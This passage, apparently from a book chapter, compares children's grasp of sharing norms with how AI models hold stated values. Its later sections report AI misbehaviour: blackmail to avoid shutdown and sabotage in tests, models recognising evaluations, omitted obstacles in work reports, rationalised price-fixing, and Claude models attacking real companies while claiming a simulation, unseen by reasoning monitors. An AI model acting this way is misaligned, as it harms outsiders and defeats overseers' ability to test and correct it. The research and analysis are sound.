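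Perhaps some children want to share equally but can't work out what half is. Chernyak, Sandham and colleagues asked 92 children aged two and a half to five to divide stickers between themselves and a sad puppet (*Solving the knowledge-behavior gap*, 2016). Children who understood counting were more likely to divide the stickers equally. The unequal splits favoured the puppet 42 times and the child 39 times, so they look more like counting mistakes than selfishness. Chernyak, Harris and Cordes later studied 316 children and found that a five-minute counting lesson made sharing fairer (*A Counting Intervention Promotes Fair Sharing in Preschoolers*, 2022).

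So poor counting is an excusing condition that adults could easily overlook. But it can't explain the museum results. Counting mistakes should make children give too many stickers about as often as too few, which would keep the average near two. The museum study also used only four stickers so that the youngest children could split them evenly.

Smith and colleagues used two games to test whether weak self-control explains why children don't follow a sharing norm they state. In one, children had to say "night" when they saw a sun and "day" when they saw a moon. In the other, they had to obey a toy bear and ignore a toy dragon. Children who did better at the sun-and-moon game shared slightly more, but only because they were older. Among children of the same age, the score hardly helped to predict sharing. Scores on the bear-and-dragon game didn't predict sharing at all.

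The children's predictions are stronger evidence. If the youngest had meant to share equally and then given in to temptation, those who were only asked to predict should have said they would share two stickers, but their average prediction was 0.94. About two-thirds of the gap between what the youngest said they should share and what they did share already appeared in the predictions. The remaining 0.44 of a sticker could be chance, since only 18 of the youngest children made predictions and only 11 had the real choice. It could also mean that a few children intended to share more than they did.

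This rules out weakness of will in Holton's sense for most of these children, because they had no intention to abandon. It doesn't rule out weakness in Davidson's sense. Someone can judge that it would be better to share, and know herself well enough to predict that she won't. But when children explained their actual choices, only 20% of the youngest children's classifiable reasons mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81% at seven and eight. The rest were reasons like "I want to keep them all". That doesn't sound like a child who has concluded that sharing would be best and is failing to do it. (The children gave these reasons after choosing, so they may have made them up to fit. A child who has just given away half her stickers will naturally say something about fairness.)

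Later work has revived the case for self-control. Lee and Song (2022), in *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers*, played one of two versions of a story to each of 64 three- and four-year-olds in and around Seoul. In both, a mother tells her child not to eat some sweets before dinner. In one, the child sits in front of the sweets, longing for them, and waits. In the other, the child goes off to play with LEGO. Each listener then divided seven stickers between themselves and a child they didn't know, while the experimenter faced the wall. Those who heard about the child resisting the sweets gave away 3.03 stickers on average, and the others gave 1.75. The two groups hardly differed about how many stickers it would be fair to share.

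The story seems to have changed what the children did without changing what they thought was fair, as we would expect if temptation is part of the problem. But it may also have reminded them of obeying their mothers, because the child who resists the sweets is doing as he was told. A second comparison in the same experiment points the other way. The experimenter asked half of the children to share as many stickers as they wanted and the other half to share as many as they should. The first group gave 2.37 stickers on average and the second gave 2.41. The word "should" had no obvious effect, though with 32 children in each group the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a sticker. Lee and Song report that in earlier research the word did make six- to nine-year-olds share more.

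The competing desire may be a dislike of having less than another child, rather than simple greed. *The developmental origins of fairness* (Blake, McAuliffe and Warneken, 2014) describes an experiment in which one child could accept or reject an allocation of sweets for herself and another child. If she rejected it, neither got anything. Four- to seven-year-olds accepted four sweets for themselves and one for the other child, but tended to reject one for themselves and four for the other, which a purely greedy child would have accepted. From about eight, children tended to reject both allocations and said they did so because of fairness. A five-year-old who shouts "That's not fair!" when she gets less may therefore only dislike being behind, so we learn more from what she says when she gets more.

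Blake and colleagues also report that when two three-year-olds work together to get a reward, they share it equally without being told to. So quite young children follow the norm in some settings, but not when a stranger hands them a pile of stickers and says the stickers are theirs.

### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

When a four-year-old says that he should share, he may mean only that adults require it. If so, he should think it fine to keep everything once an adult permits it. The psychologists Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana developed the moral/conventional task, which tests whether children think an act becomes acceptable when an authority allows it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three agree that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting or pulling hair would still be unacceptable. Turiel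 and his colleagues call rules like the one against talking conventional and rules like the one against hitting moral.

For hitting, the task works fairly well as a test of whether a child merely has a belief about the norm. A child who thought hitting was wrong only because the teacher forbids it would have no reason to call it wrong once the teacher allowed it. But the child may know that his parents and nearly everyone else also forbid hitting, and he could be reporting their rule when he disagrees with the teacher.

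A child who says the teacher could suspend a norm may still hold it. Like the British driver who thinks she ought to keep left, he may believe that one really ought to follow the class rules, whatever they are. Adults sometimes let authorities suspend even norms against harm. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found in 2007 that people were much readier to accept the physical abuse of military trainees if the authorities had approved it. Presumably most of those people were giving their own view of the abuse, not just reporting society's view.

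The results for sharing are less clear. Yucel, Drell and colleagues (2022), in *Young children do not perceive distributional fairness as a moral norm*, found that four-year-olds thought unfair division was about as serious as wearing pajamas to school, and less serious than hitting. Six- and eight-year-olds rated it between the two. But in the first of their two studies, the children didn't separate moral from conventional rules in the usual way, and the researchers had to improve the design before they could ask about fairness.

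Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, put the teacher question to 30 four-year-olds about every act they had called bad. When one child took more chalk than another, 68% of the answers were that this would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it. The figure was 70% for acts like hitting and 64% for acts like wearing pajamas to school, and the differences were small enough to be chance. If the question can't separate hitting from wearing pajamas in children of this age, the 68% for chalk is only weak evidence against the weaker belief, though it would be good evidence on its own. The children may have thought that none of these rules depended on the teacher, or they may have just stuck to their earlier answer that the act was bad.

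Researchers have also given the task to psychopaths, who seem to know what society forbids without caring about it. If the task detects people who don't hold the norms they state, it should detect psychopaths. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, James Blair found in a small sample that psychopaths did fail to separate the two kinds of rule, but they tended to say that every act would be wrong whatever the authorities allowed. This was unexpected, because someone who believed only that society forbids hitting should say that hitting would be fine with permission. A common explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy, and so don't see what makes hitting different from a breach of etiquette. But a prisoner or patient who hopes for release also has a motive to call everything wrong.

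Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that motive in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners. They made the prisoners sort acts into the two kinds, so the prisoners couldn't call everything morally wrong. Overall psychopathy then didn't predict how accurately a prisoner sorted the acts, though some of its components did. The studies conflict over whether psychopaths can tell the two kinds of rule apart, but not over whether psychopaths hold the rules, because someone can sort acts correctly just by knowing how other people sort them.

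It may be better to ask separately what a child believes and what he thinks others believe. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which researchers asked some people whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. People with strong psychopathic traits seemed to differ from others both in their own standards and in their idea of society's. We could ask a child "What do your teachers think you should do?" and, on another day, "What do you think?" A child who gives different answers has at least noticed that the questions differ. If he gives the same answer to both, he may hold the norm, or he may think that a good boy agrees with his teachers.

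### Known, accepted or cared about

Smith and colleagues conclude that the youngest children know and accept the norm of equal sharing but give it little weight against their own desires, and that children give it more weight as they get older. This conclusion falls between the view that three-year-olds fully hold the norm and the view that they know only what adults require.

There is evidence against both extremes. A child who fully held the norm would at least plan to follow it, or mention it when explaining what she did. On the other hand, when the youngest children said how many stickers they should share, 90% of their classifiable reasons mentioned fairness or kindness. The experimenter had only asked for a number, so hardly any child would have got those reasons from the question. Yucel and colleagues also note that from about age three, children enforce fairness norms on others. A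 child who only knew the rule could do that too, for the pleasure of correcting people, but it is also something that people who hold a norm typically do.

The word "weight" could mean two things, though. A child might believe that she ought to share but not care much about doing what she ought. Or she might believe that one is supposed to share, just as one is supposed to say "thank you" for an unwanted gift, and not yet have a view of her own. An internalist would add that if she has no motivation to share, she can't be in the first position. The museum study can't distinguish between these possibilities. The youngest children kept their stickers in front of an adult, but that doesn't help much, because the adult had just told them that they could.

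In-between belief describes the three- and four-year-olds best. They state the norm, give the right sort of reason for it, apply it to others, and follow it after working together. But they don't plan by it, and they rarely think of it when explaining what they have kept. Giving up half of something you love is fairly hard at that age, so failing to do it is weaker evidence against holding the norm than failing to say "two" would be. Telling such a child again that sharing is fair is unlikely to help, since she will agree. Letting her earn something together with a friend, or practise waiting, might help more.

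### From obeying to agreeing

Psychologists use the term "internalisation" for making a norm one's own, and most of them think it comes in degrees. Kelman expected compliance, identification and internalisation to appear under different conditions. Suppose that Anna's four-year-old son shares his crayons. If he is merely complying with his teacher, he should share when she can see him. If he identifies with his big sister, who shares hers, he should share when he is thinking of her, even if she isn't there. If he has internalised the norm, he should share whenever he has crayons and someone else has none.

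A child can start sharing regularly without any view about what people ought to give. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* explains young children's early compliance by ordinary reinforcement. A toddler gives away a toy and gets a hug, or sees another child get one for sharing, and so gives again.

Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist, distinguished willing from grudging obedience in children too young to discuss it. Her method puts a child in front of attractive toys that his mother has told him not to touch. *Maternal Psychological Problems During Pregnancy and Child Externalizing Problems*, a study of three-year-olds that uses a version of her scheme, describes how observers code the child's behaviour every 20 seconds. They record committed compliance if he seems to embrace his mother's wishes wholeheartedly and leaves the toys alone without reminders, and situational compliance if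 he needs regular prompting.

Kochanska also had the mother leave the room and watched what the child did with the forbidden toys when he thought he was alone. Children who had shown more committed compliance were more likely to leave the toys untouched, but situational compliance didn't predict this. So willingness under supervision is a useful sign of what a child will do without it. But touching those toys is wrong only because his mother has said not to. A child who doesn't touch them may have internalised "do what Mum says", and we would need a different test to find out whether he thinks people should share.

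Her questionnaire for mothers, "My Child", is broader. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* describes it as asking mothers to rate how well their child behaves when no adult is present, and whether the child is upset when others break a rule, confesses without prompting, and is eager to make amends. These are much the same signs we looked for in Anna. The weakness is clear in the item saying that the child rarely repeats forbidden behaviour "even if adult is not present", because a mother has to guess whether this is true. Her guess may depend on how often she has caught the child, and a child who is good at hiding things would score well.

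Guilt is a less reliable sign than it looks. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory distinguishes several ways of following a rule, and *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui* applies these distinctions to a traditional Chinese primer on how children should behave. Under external regulation, a child obeys to avoid punishment. Under introjection, he supervises himself, obeying so as not to feel ashamed, guilty or unworthy of being a good son. Under identified regulation, he understands the point of the rule and accepts it. (Kelman uses "identification" differently, to mean attachment to a person.) The primer warns children that bad conduct brings shame on their parents. A boy who learns this lesson thoroughly might behave well even when alone and feel guilty after a lapse, without understanding why the conduct was bad.

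A child with an introjected norm would therefore pass Kochanska's test with the toys and some of the tests for guilt. To tell whether the boy has introjected the norm or holds it, we could ask what his guilt is about. If he has kept all the crayons, he may worry that he is a bad boy, or that the girl next to him couldn't finish her drawing. Hearing "You're still a good boy" should ease the first worry, but for the second it would help more to hear that she had found some crayons of her own. Many children and adults will have both worries.

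### When the gap closes

By seven or eight, most of the children in the museum gave about as much as they said one should. They might have taken on the norm, or they might only have become better at doing what people expect. Smith and colleagues doubt that concern for reputation is the whole explanation, because other researchers found that sharing increases with age even when children choose in private. However, private sharing would also fit an introjected norm.

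In *Knowing what I should, doing what I want*, Kogut (2012) looked at how satisfied children were with their decisions about sharing. Seven- and eight-year-olds often shared half, but they were no happier when they did so than when they shared less. Children felt better after an equal division only at nine or ten. Happiness isn't necessary for holding a norm, since an adult can be unhappy about paying her taxes and still think that she ought to. But these results suggest that children can follow a norm a couple of years before they want to do what it requires.

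What other people do also starts to matter at about seven. In *Generous descriptive norms change children's pre-existing decisions and expectations about sharing behaviour*, Gonzalez-Gadea, Schlotthauer and colleagues had 111 children aged four to nine share stickers twice, and in between told them that other children shared generously or selfishly. Hearing that others were selfish didn't make either age group expect less of them. Hearing that others were generous increased sharing only in children over seven, so waiting for others to go first doesn't explain why the younger children kept their stickers. The older ones may have had something like the conditional preference Bicchieri describes, or they may have taken other children's generosity as a hint about what was right.

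Children grow into different norms depending on where they live. In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied 413 children aged five to thirteen in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and among the Shuar of Ecuador. They also asked other children and adults in each place what people should do. In middle childhood, both what children did and what they thought was right tended to move towards the norms of their own community. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* reports that children often knew the honest thing to do before they consistently did it, much as with the stickers in Boston.

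Shuar children, by contrast, focused on not wasting anything and were less concerned with dividing things equally. Their community thinks people should do the same. An observer from Boston who saw a Shuar ten-year-old accept four sweets while another child got one might think she hadn't yet learned to be fair. Before he decides she is breaking a norm, he should ask her which norm she thinks applies.

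## Judging whether an AI model has taken on a value

A language model doesn't need special training to learn that people ought to return money that isn't theirs. It first learns to predict huge amounts of human text. People often praise and blame each other in writing, so the model can't predict that text well without learning what they approve of. Its developers then train it further towards answers that people rate highly, and people like to hear that honesty matters. Both stages would lead the model to state the norm correctly, whether or not the norm governs anything else it does.

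A model's words are therefore even weaker evidence than Anna's. We assumed that 90% of people who believe only that society requires them to return money would still say that one ought to. For models the figure must be close to 100%, so a model's statement hardly changes the odds that it holds the norm.

In other ways models are easier to study than people. Researchers can stop a model in the middle of a task, change one line of what it has read, and let it continue from there as often as they like. Nobody can send Anna back to the till a hundred times with no memory of the earlier visits. (Even a complete record of what a model would do in every situation wouldn't be enough without some assumptions about how it works, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed for people.)

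### What it could mean for a model to hold a value

Developers usually speak of values rather than norms. A value such as honesty is the basis for many norms, like "don't invent sources" and "say so when you have failed".

We can judge whether a model holds a value without settling whether it is conscious, because most of the dispositions Schwitzgebel lists as typical of a belief don't depend on experience. Some are experiences, such as surprise, so if models have no experiences, they can't match the whole pattern. In this reduced sense, a model holds the value of honesty to the extent that it states norms of honesty, follows them when a lie would be useful, draws conclusions from them, judges other agents by them, and admits its lapses. It should do these things across a wide range of situations, including some that nobody trained it on. Like people, a model could have some of these dispositions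 and not others.

A model has no use for money, but its values usually compete with its task, because developers also train models to get things done, and a model can often do that faster by cheating.

It is also less clear who would hold the value. Anthropic trains its models to take on a character called Claude, whose values it describes in a document it calls a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on material about the constitution and then asked them about values. The models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. An answer about what Claude thinks may express only a belief about a character, like the mosque visitor's belief about the congregation.

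The same researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 into a story in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had another name than when it was called Claude. So some of its good conduct seems to depend on playing the role of Claude, much as Anna is honest only at the cooperative's till.

### What models say and what they choose

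Economists have long compared the preferences people state with those their choices reveal, and Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this method to AI models in *Alignment Revisited*. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several concrete cases for each. They asked a model each general question in ten different wordings and counted how often it endorsed a given principle, then counted how often its choices in the concrete cases matched that principle. The two proportions differed by 0.37 on average for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and by 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a gap that size, a model that endorses a principle nine times in ten may follow it only about half the time.

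Some of these gaps aren't lapses, though. GPT agreed that one may sacrifice one life to save five, and it let a driverless car swerve into one pedestrian to spare five, but not into two to spare five. Someone who accepts killing one person to save five hasn't said anything about killing two. Another general question, whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, is about a fact rather than a norm.

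The case about bonuses looks more like hypocrisy. GPT said that employees' pay should depend on what they contribute. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less than the others insisted on equal bonuses, GPT attributed this to a desire for more money. When GPT was the one who had contributed less in the scenario, it preferred the explanation that performance is hard to measure.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to take sides on the general questions about 84% of the time, so Gu and colleagues had no stated principles to compare with its choices.

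Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested people as well as models. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions for each, with every action expressing one of ten basic values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, then chose among four actions at a time. They also filled in a standard psychological questionnaire about the same values. Fifty-five Americans did a shorter version, and 47 of them passed the attention checks. The correlation between the values in the questionnaire and those in the choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

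By this measure, models are only a little less consistent than people. But any two of the ten models made almost the same choices, with correlations of 0.99 or more, and the average model's choices correlated at 0.99 with the average person's. This suggests that the choices depended largely on which action looked sensible in the situation. For example, someone who ranks adventure above security can still tell a stranger with debts to build up some savings.

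Huang and colleagues also told four of the models to pick the action that best fitted a given value, and they were right 88.7% of the time. When told to answer as a person who holds that value, they did slightly worse, by up to 6.6%. Matching actions to values is evidently easy for a model, as we should expect if it has learned from text which actions people connect with which values.

Perhaps models would act on their values more reliably if they reasoned first. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with 4,941 scenarios in which somebody needs guidance. For each scenario, a model stated which of the ten values advice to this person should encourage or discourage. It then wrote the advice, straight away or after four steps of reasoning, and another model judged which values the advice supported. The table shows how well the stated values matched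 the advice in 500 of the scenarios, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the advice match the stated values less well in three of the four models, somewhat as analysing their reasons made the basketball experts predict worse. With GPT-4o, values such as power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice. Rakshit and colleagues had more success rewriting the finished advice to fit the stated values than correcting the reasoning.

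The low scores are partly due to the scale, which treats a response that doesn't address a value as neutral toward it. If a model lists both security and kindness as important in a given case, then gives two sentences of advice that address only security, it loses marks without contradicting anything it stated. The judging model also disagreed with human readers fairly often.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the measured gap between the values a model states and the values it acts on depends heavily on which answers are allowed. They had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs, then choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. They ranked the values from each set of answers and correlated the two rankings. When the models always had to pick a side, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the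 models could call two values equal or say "it depends" in the pairwise comparisons, because only comparisons where the model took a side counted. When the models could give such answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they avoided choosing so often that too few choices remained to rank the values reliably.

The same model can look hypocritical or fairly consistent, depending on whether it has to give an answer. Forcing an answer may produce an opinion the model didn't have, as surveys do with people, so it seems fairer to compare the model's choices with what it says when it is free not to answer. But this comparison is bound to make the model look more consistent, because it leaves out everything the model declined to rank.

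Mahajan and colleagues also tried a reminder like the note on Anna's shopping list. They showed each model its own ranking of the values before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. If the models had merely failed to recall their values, the reminder should have helped.

In all four studies, the "actions" are themselves answers to questions. A model that picks "return the money" on behalf of an imaginary customer hasn't returned anything. In terms of the museum study, it has said how many stickers somebody should share. These studies mostly compare general statements with particular ones, so a mismatch is less like Anna's record at the till than like finding that she gives her friends advice that doesn't fit her principles. (In a sense everything a language model does is text. But some of its text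 is a command that deletes a file or sends an email, and then somebody may lose the file.)

Anthropic mentions a case closer to Anna's. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but then took part in it during a test that put the model in a business, and found reasons why this was all right.

### Narrow lessons and general ones

If a model breaks a norm that its developers want it to follow, they can train it on more examples. Kutasov and colleagues investigated what such a model learns, using tests in which the model works for a fictional organisation and can read and send emails. In one test, it finds out that it is about to be shut down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time.

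The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar stories in which the AI behaves well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the stories also discussed its values and explained its decision, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations. Anthropic had used similar stories to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those stories.

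They then tried training on conversations in which a *user* faces a moral dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. In these conversations the model faces no temptation and takes no actions. Yet they lowered the rate on the test just as much with only a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on them also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

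Like the camera above the till, training on the test itself changes behavior in one place. Training on advice had a more surprising effect. The model learned to discuss other people's dilemmas and then behaved better in its own, unlike the philosophy students who argued for famine relief and gave nothing. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened because the model learned from the advice why some actions are better than others, but learned from the stories only what to do. Whatever the explanation, we should expect a value learned in conversation to carry over to unsupervised work. A change confined to cases like the training examples could be just a habit.

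The researchers also worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without taking it in, as Aristotle's beginners recite the phrases of a science. They found, as Slocum and colleagues had with other material, that ordinary documents taught the content better than questions and answers did. They suggest that a model trained on questions and answers might learn either that the content is true or only that the assistant says such things when asked. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test. This is evidence against mere recitation, but it isn't conclusive, because training on more of these documents would probably improve both.

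### Tests that models recognise

Tests often contain moral dilemmas, so a model that has learned to recognize a dilemma may also have learned to recognize a test. If so, its behavior may depend on being observed, as Anna's may when a friend is beside her.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes what happened when Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising them. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that went with this recognition and partly suppressed it. The rate rose to about 8%. It is as though we could make Anna forget that her friend was there. (Suppressing the pattern may have disturbed other things as well, so we can't assume that the model would misbehave exactly 8% of the time in real use.)

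Newer models recognise tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card for the two models, a report on their abilities and risks. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being tested than it had found with the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which is how far a model behaves as its developers intend, but they more often failed to mention known obstacles in reports on their work. Thezvi thinks merely equal scores suggest that alignment has worsened, because tests become more misleading as models improve.

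The predecessor's scores were already in doubt. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo, which had tested GPT-6 Astra, said the model's low rate of misbehaviour wasn't substantial evidence either way because it so often recognised tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Suppose a model with the right values passes 99% of the tests it recognises as tests, and a model that only knows what the testers want passes 98%. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the model holds the values by about 1.01. More passes of the same kind add as little evidence as Anna's weekly repetitions of her norm.

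Recognizing a test can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded or rewarded, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this is partly because a model may assume the test is meant to show whether it can get past an obstacle, and so treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

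So a model may misbehave in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt. That would be a fairly good excuse, as long as the model is right about being in a test. (Tests aren't useless even so. The models with better scores in OpenAI's study still tended to behave better in real use.)

### Told that it was a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. In these exercises, a model has to find secret information on another machine in a fictional setting. The instructions said that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access, but the models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which it hasn't yet studied as closely.

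Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning about the evidence and to recklessness in pursuing the task. In July it had given an explanation close to Price's example of the man who eats a toadstool because he takes it for a mushroom. On that explanation, a model that thinks there are no outsiders has no occasion to apply a norm against harming them. Anthropic withdrew it in a longer assessment in September because it had relied too much on what the models *said* they believed.

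The three models studied closely lacked different information. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was dealing with a real company, which happened to share a name with the fictional target, but assumed almost without question that the company was part of the exercise. It did not recognise that it lacked permission. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that permission does affect its behaviour, although it had not checked whether it had permission during the incident.

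When an unreleased research model's assigned target shut down, the model went looking for it, reached the real internet, and at least spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet and attacked other companies' systems, believing they were targets for other contestants. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

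Replays make this apparent honest mistake and prompt correction less impressive. Anthropic restarted the model many times from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of the runs. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If whatever kept it going persisted, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

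The model's investigation was also biased. Anthropic showed the findings one at a time to a separate copy of the same model, which took 66% of them as signs of the real internet, while the original had taken only 31% that way. But when Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could stop without penalty if something had broken, it always stopped within four steps of finding its target gone. We would expect someone who holds a norm but is under pressure to break it to welcome such a way out. The model also admitted its bias, at least in part, whenever Anthropic raised it.

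Claude Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse. It published harmful software on a public site, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real company's database. It wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that its plan would not be okay if the site were real, then decided the site was probably simulated. A separate copy judged 79% of the evidence to be from real systems, but Mythos 5 clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident.

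Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the plan, with stronger signs that the site was real. The model said the site might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet changed what it did. After that statement, it never continued by the same route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

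We said that ignorance is a good excuse for Anna if telling her the facts would be enough to make her go back. Mythos 5 passes that test when someone tells it the facts explicitly, so it isn't simply indifferent to harming outsiders. But suppose Anna notices that her change feels too thick, tells herself that the cashier must have run out of large notes, and doesn't count it. If a stranger called out "She gave you ten too much!", Anna would hand the money back, so she passes the test too. Still, people who hold the norm usually take some care to find out whose money it is, especially when they have had a hint. Anna's ignorance excuses her only to the extent that she didn't cause it.

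It is also uncertain whether Mythos 5 knew that its actions might affect real systems. When Anthropic interrupted it to ask, it admitted that they might in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when assured that the operators wouldn't read the answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission more than half the time and stopped or cut back in only 7% of cases. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words sometimes suggested "this is real" while the model was writing that everything was simulated. But these tools can produce false output, and Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

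May says that people wouldn't rationalise unless they cared about acting morally, and one could say the same of Mythos 5. But a model may also have learned that talk of a simulation usually accompanies this kind of act in security exercises, and Mythos 5 had been told in its instructions that it was in one. In that case, "this is simulated" would be a habit of speech, not a sign that the model cared about acting morally.

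Another Anthropic experiment offers a little evidence here. In it, the model received a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. This resembles Kochanska's situational compliance, which did not predict what children would do alone.

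Mythos 5, then, is better described as partly holding the norm against harming outsiders than as either holding or lacking it. It can explain what is wrong with such an attack, and it stops when the facts are undeniable or it has recently seen the rule. But it doesn't look for the facts, and strong hints change what it says more than what it does. The research model comes closer to holding the norm, mainly because it tried to find out the facts and took a way out when it had one.

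Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident with Mythos 5 because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Similarly, most people who read about Don and his "impostor" wife took his words at face value.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. It has built an imitation of the exercise to test later models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action there about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. That statement was true, so we can't tell from these runs what they would do if it were false.
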